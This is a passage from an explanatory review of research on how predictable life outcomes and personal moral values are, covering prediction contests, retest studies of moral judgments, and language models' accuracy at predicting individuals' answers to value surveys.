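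In Hennessey's case, the survey did include a relevant question, but the answer options were too coarse. When she was nine, she was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and calls to the police, and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Many children who chose the same option presumably had nothing worse than a distant parent, but the algorithm had to treat their answers the same as hers. It predicted a grade point average of 2.71 for Hennessey, who reported 1.25.

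All four stories are persuasive, perhaps more than they should be. Many children lose a parent and keep their grades up, and a family that knows how things turned out can usually find a reason. The interviews show what kinds of things a rich survey misses, but not how much of the prediction error each kind accounts for.

They also can't show how much of the error was learning error. Lundberg and colleagues expect a lot of it was, because 12,942 variables divide children into far more groups than any survey could fill. In their example, an expert keeps only 1,000 variables and allows only pairwise interactions, which still leaves 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 families.

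### Limits of the data and limits in principle

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that a failed contest can't show that lives are inherently unpredictable, because an outcome is hard to predict only relative to some body of information, and that information keeps improving. They divide error into an epistemic part, which comes from ignorance and could in principle be removed, and an aleatoric part, which is true randomness. Epistemic error includes the effects of missing or badly measured predictors, a badly measured outcome and a model that has learned the wrong relationship. The error would be purely aleatoric if all of these were removed, but nobody can tell how close a given study has come to that point.

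On this scheme, most of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error could be epistemic. Researchers could have asked about Lola's neighbour. Someone with Bella's father's medical records might even have foreseen his death, though the interviews don't give its cause. The disagreement is partly about words, since Lundberg and colleagues never claim that irreducible error is permanent, but Yan and Rahal are right to guard against that reading. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly concludes that the contest doesn't show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, but does support the narrower claim that predictions from typically available data will probably be poor.

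The objection is limited, however. If the maximum possible accuracy is unknowable, nobody can know that current predictions fall far short of it. A social worker who has to decide this week about a child like Bella also needs to know what the existing records can support, and a limit in those records constrains that decision as much as a limit in principle would. Yan and Rahal suggest that new sources of data and newer kinds of AI are beginning to allow high accuracy. Several results from 2026 test this claim.

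### More outcomes, more people and newer models

The six outcomes in the Challenge do not appear to have been unusually difficult to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes for the same children at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Their scores were similar to those of the Challenge's winners on the five outcomes the two studies shared. The median R² across all 484 outcomes was 0.03. For the median outcome, their models improved on a regression with a single predictor by 0.01.

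A few outcomes were much more predictable. Household income reached 0.53, the child's height 0.62, and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent 0.63. These outcomes tend to persist, so an earlier measurement helps a lot in predicting them. For height, a formula that used only the child's sex and height at age 9 did about as well as the best model. Scores that combine several questions were also somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02, probably because random variation in the separate answers cancels out.

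Another possibility is that 2,121 families were too few. A Dutch contest tested this with about four million training cases. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a survey in which 1,382 people had known outcomes. Others used government registers covering the whole population, with records of jobs, income, housing and family ties going back to 1995.

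The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines two percentages: how many of the people who had a child were predicted to have one, and how many of those predicted to have a child did. Out of a perfect score of 1, the best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score, but that model still made smaller errors when the organisers tested both on the same people. The register model's score fell to 0.50 when it was trained on a sample as small as the survey's, but training it on more than about 100,000 people improved the score little.

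Newer methods did not improve the predictions. Teams using the register data tried a language model and a version of life2vec, which treats a life as a sequence of events much as a language model treats a text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method based on decision trees. The contest closed in October 2024, so a language model from late 2026 might well do better, though the registers would still not record what people want.

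Knowing what people wanted improved the predictions a great deal. A formula that used only respondents' stated plans for having children scored 0.64, compared with 0.25 for one based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. Only 38% of the survey entries beat the formula based on plans. When the organisers removed the questions about plans from two strong models, accuracy dropped substantially, and the other survey answers did not make up for the loss.

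Sivak and colleagues also estimated part of the ceiling, which Yan and Rahal's argument might seem to rule out. Two couples with identical records may both start trying for a baby in January 2021. One conceives in the first month and the other in the third year, so only one has a child before the end of 2023. The researchers simulated this kind of luck, along with miscarriage and failed contraception, in an artificial population where nothing else was uncertain. They estimated that even a model with all the relevant information would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey sample. They acknowledge that better biology might one day explain some of what they treated as chance. But they left out luck in meeting a partner or losing a job, so the real ceiling could be lower. Either way, the best model's score of 0.76 was some way below the ceiling.

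The most encouraging result comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which took a language model already trained on general text and trained it further on the lives of about 65,000 Germans, written as lists of events in ordinary words. Given a history cut off at a random point, the model predicted the next type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. The gap was much wider when the person's age at the event also had to be predicted, at 35.3% against 15.0%. *LifeSentence* used far fewer people than life2vec, which had needed records on six million Danes. General text can already teach a model that apprenticeships lead to vocational certificates, so the model doesn't have to learn this from the life histories and its learning error can be smaller.

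That is real progress, but on an easier question, because the next event in a life often comes soon, and some events follow others almost automatically, as leaving military service follows joining it. Predictions over a whole lifespan remain very poor. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best algorithm for predicting age at death from social and demographic facts had an R² of 0.013 and predicted that most people would die between the ages of 76 and 82.

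The later results change the overall conclusion less than Yan and Rahal hoped. They show that the Challenge's low scores were not peculiar to its six outcomes, and that its small sample does not fully explain them. They also show that the answer to a direct question can be more useful for prediction than decades of official records.

### How far the comparison with values holds

The algorithm mispredicted Bella's and Charles's grades because six years passed between the last measurement and the outcome. Predicting someone's present values involves no such gap, which removes one of the main reasons that life outcomes are hard to predict. If a woman answers 30 moral questions this morning and a model predicts her answer to one more, there is little time for an event such as a death in the family to change her mind.

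The other sources of error, including learning error, remain. Like Lola's neighbour, the hospice where an assistant's user lost her father is important to one person and absent from any standard list of questions. Coarse measurement is probably as much of a problem for values as it was for Hennessey's relationship with her mother. Two people may both strongly agree that religion guides their lives, even if one only goes to church at Christmas and the other would refuse a blood transfusion.

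Another advantage of predicting values is that a model's developer can ask people about them. The Dutch contest suggests how much asking helps, but probably understates the benefit, because someone who plans to have a child still needs a willing partner and some luck. Someone who says she opposes assisted dying has already given the judgment that the model was supposed to predict. But an assistant that asked about everything would be useless, so it has to predict most judgments from the few it has asked about. People may also give different answers when asked the same moral question twice, a source of error that the Dutch researchers didn't have to worry about because a birth is a settled fact once it has happened.

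Predictions of future values bring the gap back. Yan and Rahal point out that it is easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than three elections from now. Among the 484 outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues predicted from data at least six years old are several that resemble value judgments:

| Statement | Who answered | R² of the best model | R² with one predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
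| My religious faith is an important guide for my daily life | Caregiver | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| The police create more problems than they solve | Teenager | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| I have a great deal of respect for the police | Teenager | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Laws are made to be broken | Teenager | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The caregivers' faith was among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, while the teenagers' views of law and the police were nearly as hard to predict as whether a family would be evicted. Age may be part of the reason, since a nine-year-old has barely begun to form a view of the police. Caregivers had also answered many of the same questions in earlier rounds, which the children often hadn't. Earlier answers can't fully explain the gap, because outcomes about parents were easier to predict even when nobody had measured them before. Some of the unexplained variation must also be noise in single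 survey answers, so these figures understate how predictable a person's lasting outlook was.

Lundberg and colleagues were less pessimistic about predictions over a very short period and predictions where an earlier measurement of the same thing is a good guide. An AI assistant's everyday work often meets both conditions. It predicts what its user would want this afternoon, and it may have seen her make a similar choice last week. If her views change, it can find out by asking again. Signing a document today to govern her medical care in 2040 is closer to the task of the Challenge's teams, who knew a great deal about children at age nine and had to predict their lives as teenagers.

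## Asking people the same moral question twice

An assistant can rely on a choice it saw its user make last week only if she would choose the same way again. Several studies have measured how often people give the same answer when they are asked a moral question twice.

### Six dilemmas, a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all British, six stories in which somebody could save five lives by causing one death. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can push a switch that sends it into a room with one. In another, a surgeon could kill a patient during a routine operation and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for "neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same acts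 again. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second round so that people would be less likely to remember the stories.

About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. It's hard to tell from a correlation how many people changed sides, so the researchers also counted the ratings that crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or back, and found that 14% did. The average crossing covered 3.6 points on a six-point-long scale, so few of these people can have been close to the middle both times. Another 11% of ratings moved onto the midpoint or off it.

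Only 8% of people reversed their judgment of the surgeon, but 20% reversed their judgment of the gas switch. Overall, 54% of people reversed at least one judgment and only about 5% reversed three or more, so a few careless participants can't explain the reversals. The rate could be higher among the general public, because the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check.

Psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma of this kind to classify people as willing or unwilling to sacrifice one life for several. Based on these figures, about one person in seven would get the opposite label a week later.

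### Did people have reasons?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round to see whether they had changed their answers after further thought. Of those invited, 241 completed the round properly.

They first checked whether the changes lasted. If a person's answers are pure noise, each independent of the others, and her first two differ, her third is equally likely to match either, so half of the reversed judgments should reverse again. If she changed her answer because an argument persuaded her, hardly any should. In the data, the odds of a reversal were about five times higher for judgments that had already reversed once. Since 12% of all judgments reversed between the second and third rounds, those odds imply that very roughly a third of the earlier reversals were followed by another. That is closer to what noise would produce than to what persuasion would,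 but some changes probably did last.

Open-minded and reflective people were not clearly more likely to change their ratings either. When the researchers asked directly, 47% of participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between rounds, and 16% said they had changed their minds as a result. Those 16% accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. None of these three tests is decisive, because people are often wrong about why they judged as they did, and someone could be persuaded one week and persuaded back the next. Still, none of them found a lot of reasoned change, although each could have.

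Nobody knows what caused the other reversals. Tiredness and mood are obvious candidates, but the study didn't measure them. Some participants may also have given an online story about a shark less thought than they would give a real emergency, in which case their values are more stable than their answers were.

### Moral questionnaires

Philosophers designed these dilemmas to be difficult, so people might be steadier on ordinary moral questions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires that measure how far people agree with general statements, for example that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire gives scores for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire gives seven scores, including ones for family, bravery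 and property.

| What people judged | People | Time between askings | Retest correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sacrificial dilemmas | 288 | 6–8 days | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Moral Foundations, one study | 123 | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, another study | 137 | a month | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation | 137 | a month | 0.66 to 0.87 |

The retest correlations for the dilemmas are well within the range of those for the questionnaires. The questionnaires had longer gaps between askings, but each of their scores combines several statements, which reduces noise. The sample seems to matter as much as the type of question. Fairness had a retest correlation of 0.68 in one study of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 0.46 in the other.

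### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Asking a person the same question twice can show that her answer changed, but not which answer she usually gives. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked many more times. In the larger of their two studies, people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of patients and chose who in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to disguise the repetition.

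Almost everyone agreed about who should get the kidney in three of these pairs, and individuals gave their usual answer about 99% of the time or more. The other three pairs divided people, and individuals gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put the overall rate of changed answers on controversial cases at around 10–18%, although their figures for individual cases range only from 10% to 14%. Some people split their answers almost evenly between the two options, while others always gave the same answer. Only 52 people gave enough answers to analyse, and just five of them were consistent on all six pairs.

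Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. This time the descriptions contained eight facts about each patient, including drinking habits and the chance that their body would reject the kidney. People departed from their usual answers about 6% of the time on the easiest pairs and 20% on the hardest. Keswani and colleagues call this response instability.

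These figures slightly understate how inconsistent the least consistent people are. Both teams identified each person's usual answer after seeing all her answers, and chance alone can make one answer more common. Someone who chose between the same pair six times by flipping a coin would, on average, appear to give her "usual" answer 66% of the time.

Both teams also looked for model instability, a change in the weight a person appears to give each factor when choosing. They fitted a separate formula to each session's choices, as Goldberg did with psychologists' ratings, and compared the formulas' predictions for new pairs of patients. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, formulas from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs. Formulas for two different people agreed on 73%, so one person's formulas seemed only slightly more alike than those of different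 people.

That comparison is probably too harsh. Sixty choices are few for fitting a formula, and even an imaginary judge who applied fixed rules without error produced formulas that matched on only 89% of pairs. The formulas for different people also drew on all of their sessions, which reduced noise and narrowed the gap. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide, but a judge with fixed weights who made occasional random errors would also fall below 89%.

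### Why hard cases flip more often

People don't seem to change their answers out of haste. On one controversial pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they gave their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. Misclicks can't explain much either, because a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Having many facts to weigh isn't enough to explain the changes, since one easy pair differed in all five facts, as did the three controversial pairs, yet people were 99% consistent on it.

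The best explanation is that the hard cases are close calls. Both teams used the Bradley–Terry model, which scores each patient with a linear formula based on the person's weights. If D is patient A's score minus patient B's, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{chooses A})}{P(\text{chooses B})}=D \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{chooses A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}$$

A woman might give a weight of 0.2 to each year of life gained and 0.9 to each dependent child. If patient A would gain ten more years than patient B and they are otherwise alike, D is 2 and she chooses A 88% of the time. If B also has two more dependent children than A, D falls to 0.2 and she chooses A only 55% of the time. Her weights are the same in both cases, but in the second a passing thought about the children is enough to change her answer.

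On the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that people tended to answer more consistently when the gap in scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43). They had estimated the weights partly from those same answers, which could have exaggerated the link. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from the other pairs, and they also found that people were less consistent when the scores were close.

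Someone building a value model learns little about a person from easy cases, because nearly everybody answers them alike. Close calls show how she weighs her priorities against each other, but her answers to them are the least consistent. In some of them she may have no preference. If she thinks two patients are equally deserving, she can choose differently on different days without changing her values.

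### The accuracy ceiling

Retest data can also show how well the best possible model could do on a yes-or-no question. Suppose a person gives her usual answer with probability p, which is at least one half, and each answer is independent of the others. She repeats herself if she gives the usual answer twice or the unusual one twice, so

$$\text{retest agreement}=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

A model that knows her usual answer and always predicts it is right with probability p. Nothing can do better without some clue about how she will answer on that particular day. If p is 0.9, the model is right 90% of the time, but her retest agreement is only 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. The model matches her answers more often than she does, because

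$$p-\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]=(1-p)(2p-1)$$

and the right-hand side is never negative. Comparing two of her answers gives noise two chances to interfere, whereas the model's prediction doesn't vary. Goldberg's formulas had the same advantage over the psychologists they imitated.

Researchers usually know only the average agreement across many people and questions, which isn't enough to determine the best possible accuracy in predicting answers. Suppose the average is 80%. If each person gives their more common answer to each question with the same probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8, so p = (1 + √0.6)/2, and the best possible accuracy is about 89%. If instead 60% of the answers are completely fixed and the other 40% are coin flips, the average agreement is still 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, but the best possible accuracy is only 80%, because nobody can predict a coin flip more than half the time.

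Every other mixture falls between these two. For an average agreement of A,

$$A\;\le\;\text{best accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

To see why, let d = 2p − 1, which lies between 0 and 1. Agreement is then (1 + d²)/2 and accuracy is (1 + d)/2. The average of d can't be less than the average of d² or more than the square root of that average. For questions with more than two options, the upper limit on accuracy is at most √A. Agreement in Park and colleagues' American sample was 79.5%, so the best possible accuracy is between 79.5% and about 89%.

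Asking the same question more than twice narrows the possible range for the ceiling on prediction accuracy. On one of the controversial kidney pairs, Boerstler and colleagues' participants gave their usual answer 85.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points between people. If p is the share of the time a person gives their usual answer, the average of p² is 0.858² + 0.141², or about 0.756, and the average agreement between two askings is 1 − 2 × (0.858 − 0.756), or about 80%. From that agreement alone, the ceiling could be anywhere between 80% and 89%. The repeated askings put it at about 86%, which is above the minimum because people's steadiness varied less than in the mixture of fixed answers and coin flips.

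The assumption that the answers are independent can fail in two ways. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. If they do so a quarter of the time and observed agreement is 80%, agreement among fresh answers is only about 73%, and the ceiling falls to somewhere between 73% and 84%. People may also change their minds, which makes the estimate too low. If everyone is completely certain each time they are asked, but 20% have permanently changed their minds by the second asking, agreement is again 80%, yet a model that learned of each change could be right every time.

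The ceiling also applies only to predicting a person's answer on a particular day. If the target is the person's usual answer, a model that always predicts that answer scores 100%, however often the person answers differently.

### Prediction errors for unsteady people

Keswani and colleagues measured how much instability reduces the accuracy of predictions. They split participants at the median on both response stability and model stability, then trained small neural networks on each person's choices. The networks' error rate on choices left out of training was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people below the median on both measures than for the 147 people above it on both.

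People's inconsistency adds two kinds of error. It adds learning error because the network trains on noisy answers, and irreducible error because the answers it has to predict are also noisy. Asking more questions would reduce only the learning error. The team also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers combined. Its error rates for the two groups differed by only five points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Because GPT-2 is so old, its results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

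For the least consistent people, networks trained on one session also made more errors the later the session they had to predict, and the trend was clear in three of four tests. Independent noise can't explain this, since it would add as much error on the first day as on the last. These people may have changed their priorities or become more careless as the sessions went on.

The steadier participants also changed, gradually relying more on the one fact they cared about most. Either they were tired and took a shortcut, or practice had clarified their views. Their choices would look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. Whether an AI should follow the earlier or the later answer is a separate question.

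### Changing the wording

Rewording a moral question can change people's answers even if the facts stay the same. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a disease threatens 600 people. When participants were told that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When another group was told that 400 would die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it.

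Few wording effects are that large. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 109 articles that compared positive descriptions of moral choices, such as lives saved, with negative ones, such as lives lost. When different people saw each version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak results were rarer than expected, probably because many went unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22. An effect of that size would turn an even split into roughly 59 to 41.

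A nine-point shift in a group doesn't show how many individuals changed their answers. Nine people in a hundred may have changed, or 30 may have moved one way and 21 the other. Researchers have to show both versions to the same people to find out, and they did so in only 19 of the articles. They also found an effect there, of 0.67, but it's on a different scale and can't be compared with the other figures. In *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four kinds of framing this way and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

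Some apparent wording effects may be reasonable responses to a difference in meaning. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) found that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Someone can think, without contradiction, that a frightened man did wrong and that nobody should blame him. The order of questions can also matter, but less reliably. *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) found that order changed people's responses to one set of dilemmas but made no major difference to two others.

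### Changing the method

The method of asking can matter much more than the wording. In a series of experiments with 719 people, *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared killing a person directly and violently to save many others with causing a person's death indirectly to save a few.

The clearest evidence about individuals comes from 134 students who attended two sessions about two weeks apart. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), the team's earlier poster, reports that in one session the students chose between two acts or rated them. A direct killing that saved 100 people came out ahead of an indirect killing that saved five in 53% of cases. In the other session, the researchers left out one of the numbers and asked the students to fill it in so that the two acts would be equally right. If a student wrote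 that a direct killing would have to save 30 people to be as right as an indirect one that saved five, then saving 100 would make the direct killing the better act. By this method, the direct killing came out ahead in 86% of cases.

Perhaps filling in a number makes people think about numbers, while choosing between the acts makes them think about the violence. Lemli and Landy (2025) found a similar pattern in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, where people compared a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. Participants put more weight on effectiveness when they filled in numbers than when they chose between the treatments or rated them.

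A shift from 53% to 86% is too large and too consistent in direction to be the kind of noise that made people reverse their judgments of the gas switch. A value model that knows how the question was asked can learn to allow for the difference, so the effect doesn't have to add to irreducible error. But the model can't treat answers from the two methods as interchangeable. A hospital that asked a woman how many extra months of life would justify a painful treatment could predict her answers to similar questions well and still be wrong about which treatment she'd choose. The idea of a "usual answer" also becomes less clear, since she may have one for each method.

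### How long moral views last

The limited evidence suggests that people's answers are still recognisable after several years, despite how much they change within two weeks. Rehren reanalysed data that the political scientists Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith had collected from 127 people, who completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. The first gap was about two and a half years and the second about one year.

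| Moral foundation | Correlation after 2.5 years | Correlation after 1 year | Crossed the midpoint after 2.5 years | Crossed the midpoint after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.69 | 0.81 | 13% | 10% |
| Fairness | 0.71 | 0.73 | 16% | 14% |
| Loyalty | 0.72 | 0.76 | 13% | 14% |
| Authority | 0.68 | 0.81 | 17% | 11% |
| Purity | 0.73 | 0.83 | 20% | 15% |

Views drifted somewhat, since the correlations were lower over the longer gap. But after two and a half years, people had reversed their position on 13% to 20% of the statements, not much more than the 14% of dilemma judgments that reversed in a week. If answers to the statements are about as noisy in the short run as answers to the dilemmas, most of these reversals were probably noise that would also have shown up within a week. Nobody asked these 127 people again after a week, so the comparison relies on different people answering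 different questions.

An assistant therefore shouldn't conclude from one unexpected answer that its user's values have changed. The answer is more likely to be a temporary departure from her usual view, especially on a close call. A real change becomes much more likely if she gives the new answer several times over a few weeks. As noted earlier, people's most important values are the most stable, so the assistant should expect hers to change more slowly than her other priorities.

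## Predicting answers to value surveys

Researchers use the World Values Survey to test how well language models can infer a person's views from a few facts about her. The survey covers religion, politics, trust, work and ethics in dozens of countries. Researchers give a model some of a person's answers, or only demographic details such as her age and education, and have it predict answers they held back.

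### Two hundred answers about one person

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this kind, IndieValueCatalog, built from the answers of 93,279 people. The researchers turned 253 survey questions into first-person statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, they gave a model up to 200 statements that matched the person's answers, then had it choose the statement that person would agree with on each of 39 other questions.

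Leading models at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly in about 55–65% of cases. The table compares GPT-4o with several alternatives. The broad statements mostly offer two options, such as being satisfied or dissatisfied with life, and the detailed ones add degrees of each.

| Method | Broad statements | Detailed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
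| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Answer of the most similar person | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| Most common answer among similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

The 200 statements improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the broad questions by almost nine points, but it was still slightly less accurate than a baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone. One reason is that GPT-4o often mispredicted what most people think. With no information about the person, it was ten points less accurate than that baseline.

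A much simpler method did better with the same 200 statements. It found the people in the rest of the survey who shared the most answers with the person, and predicted their most common answer. Copying the single most similar person was less accurate, probably because one person's answer is noisier than the most common answer in a group.

The best possible predictor must do at least as well as this search, so at least ten points of GPT-4o's error on the broad statements were learning error, meaning that the model did not use relevant information in its prompt. On the detailed statements, GPT-4o did worse with 200 statements than with demographics alone. However, the search had an advantage that Ahn and colleagues point out about a similar comparison. A statistical method learns from other people's answers to the question it has to predict, which the language model never receives.

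Training removed most of the disadvantage. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 54.3% on the broad statements before Jiang and colleagues trained it on other people's answers and 74.7% afterwards. That is only a point above the search for similar people. Both methods may be close to the limit of what 200 answers reveal, or they may have missed the same faint patterns, as the teams with similar results in the Fragile Families Challenge could have. Nobody asked these 800 people the same questions again, so it's unclear how many of the remaining errors come from noise in their answers.

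### Predicting from demographics alone

Many commercial simulations use only a demographic profile. Chen and colleagues tested four models with only this information on ten questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They compared the models with the demographic lookup table described earlier.

| Predictor | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
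|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

No model beat the lookup table on the American questions, and all four scored 13.9 to 21.8 points below it on the World Values Survey. That gap makes the models look worse than they were, because most of the 16 questions used a ten-point scale, for example to ask how important God is in a person's life, and a prediction of 7 counted as wrong if the answer was 8. The lookup table was off by 1.74 points on average and Sonnet 4.6 by 1.84. The models were usually in roughly the right part of the scale, but they were still less accurate than a table that anyone with the survey data could build.

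The models' predictions also depended partly on the order of the answer options. When Chen and colleagues reversed that order, the two Claude models changed about 10% of their predictions on the American survey and 14% to 23% on the World Values Survey.

Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable model in this benchmark, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 language models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked them to fill in a questionnaire about work. They found no clear improvement from newer releases in any of ten product lines, and in five the newest release did worse than an earlier one. But their score measured how closely the simulated employees resembled the real ones as a group, not whether each prediction was right. They also kept the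 models' reasoning to a minimum, and Chen and colleagues allowed no explanation, so a current model that reasons at length might do better.

Better reasoning can't supply facts that a profile leaves out, though. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also fitted a regression to other employees' profiles and answers. Its forecasts of individual answers were only 1.0% better than forecasts based only on how often other employees gave each answer. Age, job and type of employer are apparently of very little use for predicting how someone feels about her work. If so, most of the error in this case can't be reduced without collecting different information.

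In other surveys, demographics contain a little more information than the models use. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested open models on the European Social Survey. Within countries, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.03 with people's answers, while a regression on age, gender, education, income and left–right position typically reached 0.21. That regression still explained only about 4% of the differences in answers between people in the same country.

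### Why demographic prompts lead to stereotypes

A model that knows only that a woman is 45, has a degree and lives in a city can do little except predict what such women typically think. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in seven models in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, using 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey. For each person, they compared the model's predictions and the person's own answers to see which were closer to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. If the predictions were the answers of another real member of the group, they would be closer about half the time. For the five models with the clearest effect, the predictions were closer for 55% to 83% of people. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 81%.

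Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but their measure would also count against a model that made the best possible predictions from demographics alone. Those predictions are the group's average answers, which are closer to the centre of the group than almost any real member's answers. A high rate therefore shows that a model is relying on group averages, which may be the best it can do. This becomes a mistake if the model still predicts the typical answer after the woman has told it that she disagrees.

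The same reasoning applies to findings that simulated people are too alike. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six recent models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from their circumstances and attitudes. Among people with similar incomes, the predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the real answers. If a profile accounts for 16% of the variation in life satisfaction, the best possible predictions have a standard deviation 40% (√0.16) as large as that of the real answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions had about that much variation. Predictions with so little variation would still badly mislead a government that wanted to know how many people are miserable.

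Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups, which is harder to excuse. Chen and colleagues found that Americans' political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's predictions of that confidence. On whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, the gap between education levels was less than five percentage points among real respondents and 74 points among simulated ones.

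Part of this exaggeration comes from making the model choose a single answer. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement. A model that predicts each group's most common answer will predict that every conservative agrees and every liberal disagrees, even if it has estimated the percentages correctly. But the models still exaggerated how much demographics matter when Chen and colleagues also had them give a probability for each option.

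Zhong and colleagues tested whether an assistant could avoid stereotypes by learning about its user through conversation, using simulated chats about careers and investments in which the user's demographic details came out gradually. With these chats, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the group's typical answers for only 32% of people, but they did not predict individuals' answers any better. Their average correlation with each person's answers was 0.61 when the model had a demographic profile, 0.54 to 0.57 when it had a conversation, and 0.58 when it knew nothing about the person. Another language model had written the chats from the demographic profiles, so they contained no new evidence about what the person valued, whereas a real user would probably reveal more.

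### Demographics compared with earlier opinions

Some language models gain little from a person's earlier opinions when predicting her values, even though those opinions seem like better evidence than her age or income. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) used the records of 5,775 people on Debate.org, a website where users took sides in debates. They gave nine small open models a user's demographic details, the user's earlier positions (16 on average), or both, and had them predict the user's later positions. They removed earlier positions that nearly repeated the one to be predicted.

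The score combines accuracy on "agree" and "disagree", and random guessing gets about 50. The models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with earlier positions and 57.8 with both. Earlier positions helped much more than demographics on subjects such as cars and travel, but no more than demographics on politics.

That result for politics is less surprising because the demographic details included each user's political and religious ideology. A user who listed himself as agnostic, for example, had already given much of his answer to whether God exists. Chen and colleagues' profiles of Americans also included political views and party. When demographics predict opinions well, it is worth checking whether the demographic details include opinions.

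Sorensen and colleagues give a better idea of how informative each kind of data is, because they trained a separate model to use each kind. A person's own ratings generally helped more than demographics. The researchers also had a language model condense those ratings into a short written description of the person's values. This description kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings and was more informative than demographics except on American political opinions. The person can also read the description and correct it.

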